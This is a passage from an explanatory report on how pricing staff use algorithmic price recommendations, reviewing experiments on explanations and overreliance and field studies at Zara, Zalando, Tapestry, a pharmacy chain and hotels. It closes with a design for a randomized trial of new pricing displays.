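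The two findings are compatible because the mazes and the biographies were hard in different ways. Anyone patient enough can find the exit of a large maze, though doing so is tedious. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it is hard to classify because it fits more than one profession.

Pricing is hard both because the evidence is tedious to check and because some decisions are close. A display that puts the evidence in one place could help a manager check occupancy figures for forty flats. A list of factors is less likely to help her decide whether a slow winter justifies a price of $2,060 or $2,140, because she has no firm answer of her own to compare with the model's.

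### Explanations that cite evidence

Written reasons are also easier to check when they point to something specific, such as the rent of Flat B. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change its answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

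The researchers also checked which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that the team would choose its answer. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both. Teams were also drawn to superficial features, such as quotation marks and wording that resembled the question. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

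Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the 12% may partly reflect better AI systems or easier questions. Quiz players also have the question in front of them and can check a cited clue immediately. A manager could check a recommendation as quickly only if the pricing assistant cited something like a signed lease, with its date and address.

### When people know something the model doesn't

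Simple checks use information that the software already has, but staff can also catch errors by using information it lacks. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) show how much this can add in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, which analysed estimates by 101 people of the prices of 15 houses in California. A model priced the houses from their address, size and number of rooms. About half of the participants saw only these facts, while the others also saw a photograph of each house. Everyone made an estimate, saw the model's price and a range, and then gave a final answer.

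| Average error | No photograph | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People who had both the photograph and the model's price were more accurate than people alone or the model alone. Their average error was about $15,000 smaller than the model's (p < 0.001). For people without photographs, the average error was only about $3,000 smaller than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

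The photograph reduced people's error by about $51,000 when they worked without the model, but by only about $12,000 when they had its help. Some of what a photograph shows, such as a large house in an expensive area, was already in the model's data. People may also not have fully used the rest.

The participants had two advantages that a leasing manager may lack. The photograph was on the screen, and the researchers had stressed that it wasn't part of the model's input. The manager may have to remember the roadworks herself and realise that the model has no data on them.

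### A list of what the model does not know

If a display shows only the factors the model used, the manager has to notice for herself that the roadworks are missing. A vendor could instead list what the model leaves out: "This rent does not account for street works, noise or recent repairs." That list might help her more, because it would prompt her to think about what she knows.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 664 people who estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. One group heard nothing about the missing facts, another learned at the start what they were, and a third also saw a reminder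 beside every house.

After practising on 12 houses, where they learned the true prices, participants priced 12 more. All three groups did better than the model:

| What people learned about the missing facts | Average error, compared with the model's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $17,466 smaller |
| A notice at the start | $15,560 smaller |
| The notice and a reminder with every house | $20,226 smaller |

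Neither version of the list significantly improved accuracy overall, and people with less experience of browsing homes did worse with the single notice than with none. The constant reminders led experienced participants to rely more on a combination of the model's price and the missing facts.

The list may have helped so little because people didn't need it. With only eight facts and immediate feedback, most participants in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the quality rating. A leasing manager has to remember the roadworks, because they aren't on her screen, and she waits weeks for feedback. A reminder could do more for her, though the experiment can't show that it would.

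A list of information the model lacks could give staff an excuse to ignore the software. One experienced participant dismissed the model's prices altogether because they were missing information. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* identifies a related theoretical risk, that an algorithm designed for people who think about why it showed them certain information may confuse people who don't. A manager might also assume that the model has covered everything that isn't on the list.

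Even information the model lacks may add little to its accuracy. Heating type predicted price well on its own, but adding it to the Ames model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the quality rating, because the model's other inputs already captured most of the same information. Similarly, a manager who raises the rent for a good view may be counting the view twice if the model already uses the last tenant's rent, which included the value of the view.

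### Adjusting instead of splitting the difference

Once the manager has remembered the roadworks, she still has to decide how far to change the price. People often adjust too little or too much. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable.

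A manager can make both mistakes by giving every recommendation the same weight. Suppose she would have asked $2,060 for both the flat beside the roadworks and the one on the rear courtyard, and the recommended price for each is $2,140. If she always moves 60% of the way towards the recommendation, she asks $2,108 for both. That may be too much for the flat beside the roadworks and is too little for the one on the courtyard.

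She would do better to start from $2,140 and change it only for facts that the model lacks. If she thinks the noise will lower what tenants will pay by $80, she asks $2,060 for the flat on the street and leaves the courtyard flat at $2,140. Some of Holstein and colleagues' participants described this strategy. One assumed that the model treated the missing facts as average, then raised or lowered the model's price to suit the house.

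### Deciding before seeing the advice

A manager who sees a recommended price of $2,140 as soon as she opens the screen may never work out what price she would have set herself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. An AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

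Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. These are the results for the meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace:

| | Accepted the AI's choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

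Making people think first reduced overreliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having people answer first works better than making them pause.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with these methods (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Judging from the averages, they accepted about 67% of its right choices instead of 72%. But the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong choices widened from about 8 percentage points to 19, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart as well as more sceptical.

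Despite this benefit, people rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 instead of 2.64 on a five-point scale. The more they liked and trusted the version they used, the fewer errors they tended to catch. On the full task, which included finding a good replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking did significantly better when the AI was wrong.

A 30-second wait per flat would add 20 minutes to a morning with forty flats, and working out a price for each one could take longer. The extra time might be worthwhile if the manager uses it to remember the roadworks. In the New York flat experiments, too, the clear display did no harm when people had priced every flat before seeing the model.

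But answering first can make a mistake harder to correct. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' study always answered before they saw the AI systems' suggestions, and they kept 98% of their right answers. When one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, however, the team failed to switch to an available right answer 64.5% of the time. A manager who writes down $2,060 out of habit might similarly give too much weight to the one comparable that supports it.

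Pricing software could use a manager's first price to decide what to show her next. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) studies this kind of design with data from Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment. The system receives a person's first estimate and then chooses one of nine actions. A pricing product might, for instance, show detailed evidence only for flats where the manager's price is far from its own.

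### Evidence without a recommendation

Software could also leave out the recommendation and show evidence for and against several prices. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 people who judged whether houses in Ames had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their software calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price level:

weight of evidence = log(share of houses at this price level with the feature ÷ share of other houses with it)

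For example, if 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction but only 20% of other houses do, excellent construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.10, in favour of a high price. If 30% of high-priced houses have another feature and 60% of the rest do, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.69, which counts against a high price. The two weights add up to 0.41, so together the features modestly favour a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent within each group of houses, which is rarely quite true.

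One group saw the model's recommended price level and the evidence on it. The other two groups saw no recommendation. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence on all three price levels. Each participant judged 12 houses, which the researchers chose so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three levels |
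|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Gap between agreeing when it was right and when it was wrong | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence on all three levels agreed with far fewer of the model's errors and only somewhat fewer of its right answers. People who saw only the evidence behind the recommendation, with the recommendation itself hidden, disagreed with the model much more often, even when it was right. Many of them ignored the evidence, probably because they couldn't tell which price it referred to. Showing evidence on every level took no longer than showing a recommendation.

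Whether a firm would gain depends on how good its software is and what each error costs. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, 800 are sound and 200 are wrong. If staff responded as Le and colleagues' participants did, replacing the recommendation with evidence on every option would lead them to reject about 53 more sound prices and accept about 41 fewer wrong ones. They would make more mistakes in total, but if each rejected sound price cost $10 and each accepted wrong price cost $60, the firm would still save about $1,900.

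The evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and strongly away from a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Evidence on three possible rents would also leave out the roadworks.

A manager shown $2,060, $2,140 and $2,220 at least has to choose, and the roadworks are an obvious reason to choose the lowest. But she would lose the option of accepting a recommended rent with one click, which helps her get through forty flats in a morning. A firm might therefore use this kind of display only for the flats where a wrong rent would cost the most.

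## What happened when firms changed what pricing staff saw

Most of the experiments described so far used people who had no real prices to set. A better test would show explanations or price ranges to randomly chosen working pricing staff and compare their revenue with that of staff who see only the recommended price. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

Five field studies each cover part of the question:

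| Firm | What staff decided | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|
| Zara | Clearance prices | Pricing before and after the firm added revenue figures to the screen |
| Zalando | Discounts on clothes | Products with and without staff overrides |
| Tapestry | Stock for each store | Advice from a simple and a complex algorithm |
| A Chinese pharmacy chain | Drug prices | Prices set by store managers and by headquarters |
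| Nine hotels | Room prices | Recommended prices and the prices managers set |

Only Zara changed what its pricing staff saw on the screen, and it did not choose at random who saw the change.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices

Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the prices every week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven of these sales. The pricing software forecast demand and recommended the prices with the highest predicted revenue over the whole sale. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers earned more when revenue rose, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

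In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them. Most overrides were price cuts. The software's median recommended cut in a given week was zero, while the managers' median cut was 19.9%.

Managers seem to have kept using their rule from before the software arrived. They had divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. At 50 a week, 400 skirts would last eight weeks, so a manager with six weeks left in the sale would cut their price. The new screen still displayed these stock figures prominently.

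This rule sells all the stock but can reduce revenue. Suppose a store would sell 80 of its 100 coats at €60 or all 100 at €45. The higher price leaves 20 coats unsold but brings in €4,800 instead of €4,500.

The override records fit this account. Each extra week that the stock would last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point in both kinds of country. But the records can't show what managers were thinking, and a manager who knew that a style had gone out of fashion would also have had a good reason to cut the price of slow-selling stock.

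### Adding revenue to the screen

Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011 it added a score for each group of products:

score = 100 × clearance revenue ÷ value of the initial stock at regular prices

If stock worth €20,000 at regular prices has brought in €9,000, the score is 45. A manager may not know whether 45 is good. Adding the score had no significant effect on how often managers accepted recommendations.

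In summer 2012 Zara began showing managers their score from the same week of the previous year alongside the current one, so a manager could see, for example, that 45 was an improvement on 41. Acceptance of the price recommendations in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores.

Zara made each change everywhere at once, leaving no untouched group for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared the franchises with managers of Zara's own stores, because those managers had helped design the changes and the franchises had not. If the new screen also affected the company's own managers, the true effect on franchises could be larger than 9.5 points. But franchises started much lower and might have caught up anyway. The researchers call these results preliminary.

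The effect differed greatly between franchise managers, depending on how often they had accepted recommendations before:

| Earlier acceptance | After the score alone | After adding last year's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +5.3 points (not significant) | +15.3 points |
| Second quarter | −1.5 points (not significant) | +5.5 points |
| Third quarter | +1.0 point (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) |
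| Highest quarter | −16.1 points | −4.7 points |

The benchmark may well have had some effect on the most sceptical managers, since acceptance in the lowest quarter rose much more after the second change than after the first. Part of that rise is probably regression to the mean, because managers with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next. The score alone had no overall effect, yet acceptance fell sharply among the managers who had accepted the most, which is consistent with regression to the mean.

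### Did Zara's managers choose their overrides better?

A higher acceptance rate doesn't show that managers' judgment improved, since they may have accepted more wrong prices along with the sound ones. Higher revenue doesn't show it either. The revenue score improved overall between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013, as acceptance rose. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* also reports that managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue. But if the recommendations were better on average than managers' own prices, as the pilot suggests, accepting more of them would raise revenue even without better judgment. Managers with a poor season may also have overridden more because their stock wasn't selling.

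Showing managers last year's score may improve their judgment. The score doesn't indicate any particular price, but it reminds managers that their aim is revenue. This could stop them from cutting prices just to clear stock while leaving them free to override recommendations for other reasons. To test this, Zara would need to compare the revenue from each kind of override before and after the change.

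IESE Insight recommends that such tools also explain the logic behind recommendations, especially those that contradict an old rule of thumb. That is sensible advice, but Zara's changes didn't test it. The software already displayed a revenue forecast for the recommended price and recalculated it when a manager entered a different one. Managers in 2010 could therefore see how much forecast revenue they would give up by overriding a recommendation, and they still did so often.

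### What overrides were worth at Zalando

Zalando has measured the value of overrides directly. Its tool recommends discounts for about 900,000 articles in 25 countries (Gouttes, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, 2024). The algorithm's price applies unless a manager responsible for that type of product overrides it, and managers can only lower the price.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these price cuts. The first covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk, it included only the half of the managers' price cuts that looked worst. The researchers ranked the cuts by comparing the profit margins that the company's model predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price.

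They then sorted the products into clusters, so that close substitutes would mostly be in the same cluster, and blocked every override in a random half of the clusters. Managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't change their behaviour in response.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because there was little profit to start with. Without the blocks, half of these products would have made a profit and the other half a loss.

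The second experiment blocked all overrides in random clusters for 13 days. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, though managers had overridden the price of only about 7% of the product listings. For the products they had overridden, blocking had these effects:

| | Overrides predicted to do worse | Overrides predicted to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −27% | −50% |
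| Revenue | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

Blocking the better half of overrides cost Zalando about a third of the profit on those products. Across both halves, profit fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. A manager who accepted every recommended price would have given up many profitable overrides along with the bad ones.

Explanations might not fix at least one cause of the bad overrides, which is that managers set the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different one for each. A reason such as "selling well in Sweden" is of little use to someone choosing a single discount. Some of the good overrides may not have needed private information, because Zalando limits how far the algorithm can change a price in a week and managers can go beyond that limit.

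Two weeks may also be too short to measure the full effect on profit. Blocking price cuts leaves more clothes unsold, and the company may have to discount them more heavily later.

Neither experiment changed what managers saw. In interviews, managers confirmed that they sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked, and Huelden and colleagues suggest that this distrust leads to overrides. If so, explanations might reduce overrides. Whether that helped would depend on which overrides managers gave up, since giving up the better ones would cost the firm money.

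The advance ranking is useful because it separated good overrides from bad ones using only information the company already had. Zalando could use it to block the worst overrides, as the researchers propose, or to warn managers about them and let the managers decide. Zara's experience suggests that showing managers a forecast may not be enough to change their minds.

### When staff understood the algorithm

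Zalando's managers complained that they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. At Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach and Kate Spade, staff overrode an algorithm more often when they could see how it worked. These staff decide how many of each product to send to each store, so the evidence is about stock rather than prices.

*Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) describes the two algorithms that DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested in a field experiment there. Staff made half of their decisions with a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which they could easily understand. They made the other half with a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays.

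The simple algorithm takes a weighted average of past weekly sales. If a store sold 10 bags last week, 6 the week before and 4 the week before that, and the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is 5 + 1.8 + 0.8, or 7.6 bags. Someone who sees this calculation can immediately find a reason to dispute it. For example, a local festival might have made last week unusually busy, so the store needs fewer bags than the algorithm suggests.

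Staff accepted more recommendations from the complex algorithm than from the simple one, and got better results with it. According to Brown, when the two algorithms performed about equally well, staff who overruled the simple one ran out of stock more often and sold less. So the extra overrides seem to have made results worse on average.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these stock decisions. When the simple algorithm produced a surprising number, staff looked for the cause and made up a story about what the algorithm had missed. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because staff overestimated how well they understood a complex process. Staff couldn't troubleshoot the complex model in this way.

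Staff also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. This gave them another reason to accept its recommendations, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the model being hard to understand. The company also compared two different algorithms instead of showing and hiding the workings of one. Staff may have reasonably suspected that the simpler algorithm's three weeks of sales data were a poor basis for a forecast.

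The result is almost the reverse of what happened with the New York flats, where people who could see the model's formula corrected its price for an unusual flat less than people who couldn't. One difference is that Tapestry's staff knew the business. Experienced staff can think of plausible objections to a recommendation, and some of those objections will be wrong. A leasing manager shown "Season, +$70" might remember one slow spring and take the $70 off, although the model has data on many springs.

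### When demand information was one click away

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) studies a Chinese pharmacy chain that normally sets prices centrally. For the last four months of 2018, the chain let managers in 10 stores price 48 non-prescription drugs within set limits. The managers received no price recommendations and earned commission on their store's revenue. The researchers compared these drugs with similar ones in the same stores that headquarters still priced.

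For two months, managers changed prices little. In November and December, they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%, and sales of those drugs fell by 7.5%. They did not significantly change the prices of the cheaper drugs, and the average change across all 48 drugs was also not significant.

The study reports that revenue from the expensive drugs fell by 28.7%, but its other two figures, 7.5% fewer packs sold at prices 5.7% higher, imply a fall of only about 2%. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size.

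Managers with fewer than about 80 months at the company made most of the increases, and most of the increases were at stores with few competitors nearby. Managers presumably thought that customers there had nowhere else to go. They were right to consider competition but underestimated how many customers they would lose.

The researchers suspected that managers paid too much attention to price because it was easy to see, while its effect on demand was not. They tested this in a laboratory experiment with 190 people recruited online, who set prices for four products and earned more if their prices brought in more revenue. Everyone saw the average price and demand for each product. One group also saw whether competitors were nearby and whether demand was sensitive to price. The other group had to click a button and wait eight seconds for each of these facts, and could view only one at a time.

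People who saw all the information at once raised prices by 3.6% on average, compared with 5.6% for those who had to click to see it. The difference was largest when there were competitors nearby, because people who saw the information immediately then made no significant change to the price. Information about demand sensitivity had less effect, even with a note explaining it. People seem to find it easier to act on a nearby competitor than on an abstract measure of demand.

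Pricing products also often show the reasons for a recommendation only after a click. ApartmentIQ's users, for instance, open a flat's recommended rent to see the comparables. The click doesn't usually come with an eight-second wait, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But a firm that wants a leasing manager to consider two empty flats across the street should probably show them beside the recommended rent.

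A smaller increase is an improvement only if the best price is lower. The second laboratory test is more informative because the researchers set the best price below the average for 45 people and above it for another 50. Participants priced the same product 20 times and saw how much they sold after each attempt. Both groups moved towards their best price, so the feedback seems to have improved their judgment instead of just making them cautious. In the group that needed to lower its price, the average price fell by about 0.5% per round, though this only partly offset its early tendency to price too high.

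In a third test, the researchers explored why managers had concentrated on expensive drugs. They asked 99 people to rank six products by how much revenue a price change could add. Participants tended to put expensive products first, even though their bonus depended on ranking all six by possible gain.

These tests show that the layout of a pricing screen can change the prices people set, but not how staff would respond to the same information beside a recommended price, which may already reflect competition.

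### When changing the price is too much work

All of these displays depend on the manager considering the recommendation, and managers at the nine hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied often seem not to have done so. The hotels were mostly family-run, with about 50 rooms, and pricing took up only a small part of the manager's week. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* attributes the managers' difficulty to the large number of recommendations.

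Garcia and colleagues model the manager's decision in three steps:

1. She sees the current price and the recommended one. She can leave the price alone at no cost.
2. If she decides to look into it, she spends some time considering what she already knows about that room and date. She can then copy the recommended price.
3. If she isn't satisfied, she spends more time gathering information and enters a price of her own.

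The hotel's loss from a bad price is

loss = η × (p − p*)²

where p is the current price, p* is the best price and η sets how costly a mistake is. The prices are measured as percentage changes since the last update. Suppose η is 5 cents. A price that is 4% too low then loses 80 cents, and one that is 10% too low loses $5. If changing the price takes $2 worth of the manager's time, she should leave it alone until it is about 6.3% off.

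The hotels' records fit this pattern. If the recommended price hadn't changed since the manager last set her own price, the chance that she would change hers on a given day was below 1%. If the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, the chance was over 11%.

Explaining the recommended price would do little about this. The manager may already believe that the room should cost 4% more but have more important work to do. An explanation also takes time to read, so it could make her less likely to act, unless it saved her more time in deciding than it took to read.

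In rough estimates from the model in a 2022 draft of the study, only about 10% of the gain from letting the software set prices came from eliminating the time spent processing information, and another 10% came from removing the exaggeration in the recommendations. Even a display that made every recommendation effortless to judge might therefore capture only a small part of the gain.

A firm that sees staff act on few recommendations could easily mistake this for distrust of the software and add a paragraph of reasons to every price. For these hotels, a button that accepts many prices at once, or automatic acceptance of small changes, would address the problem more directly. Either change would also give managers fewer chances to notice a wrong recommendation, so it makes most sense where the software is reliable and wrong prices lose little money.

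At Zara, the work of managing prices seems to have led managers to override the software rather than do nothing. Two groups of products that reached the same clearance price had to stay together for the rest of the sale, so merging them left the manager with one fewer decision every week. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price category raised the chance of an override by about 2.6 percentage points. When managers overrode the software, they tended to end up with fewer categories than it recommended. Explaining why two kinds of shirt should have different prices wouldn't have reduced the work of managing those prices.

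Franchise managers, by contrast, became about 1.5 points less likely to override with each additional category, perhaps because they let the software handle the extra work. A heavier workload can therefore lead staff to rely on the software too little or too much.

It may help to contact people only when a change is worth their time. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of an automated investment adviser that sends a recommendation when a portfolio has drifted too far from its target. Investors who used it paid more attention to drift, adjusted their portfolios more often and earned higher returns. The study was observational and didn't involve pricing, but pricing software could alert a hotel manager only when a room's price is far enough from the recommended price to justify the interruption.

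### What a trial of displays would need

Zara didn't measure whether managers chose their overrides better after it changed the screen. Zalando did measure the value of overrides, but its screen stayed the same. A firm could combine the two approaches by giving a new display to a random half of its pricing staff and blocking a random share of overrides in both halves.

Suppose staff without the display make 200 overrides in a month, and the firm estimates from the blocked ones that an override loses $10 on average, costing it $2,000 in total. If staff with the display make 100 overrides that gain $5 each, the firm earns $500. The display would have improved the monthly result of overriding by $2,500, and the firm would know that staff hadn't just given up good overrides along with bad ones.

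The firm should compare these totals instead of the average value of an override, which can rise just because staff override less often.

The trial should also assign the display to people, not to individual products. The German property professionals who saw SHAP contributions applied what they had learned to flats they priced without them, and a leasing manager who saw reasons for half of her flats would probably do the same. Assigning by person makes the trial harder to run, because a firm has far fewer pricing staff than prices. Zara had one manager for each of 56 countries in 2010, and differences between so few people could easily hide a modest effect.

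The trial would have to last long enough for the software to respond as well. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Maxime Cohen and co-authors, which found that overrides affect later recommendations by changing the sales data the algorithm learns from. A display that reduced overrides could therefore make later recommendations better or worse, and a two-week trial would probably miss that effect.

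Software vendors can most easily recruit enough people for a trial. RoomPriceGenie, for example, could introduce its next display to a random half of its hotels first and compare the two halves' revenue a few months later. A trial that blocks overrides would be harder for some vendors. RealPage's settlement with the U.S. government bars it from impeding landlords who reject its prices, so a landlord would have to run that trial on its own staff.
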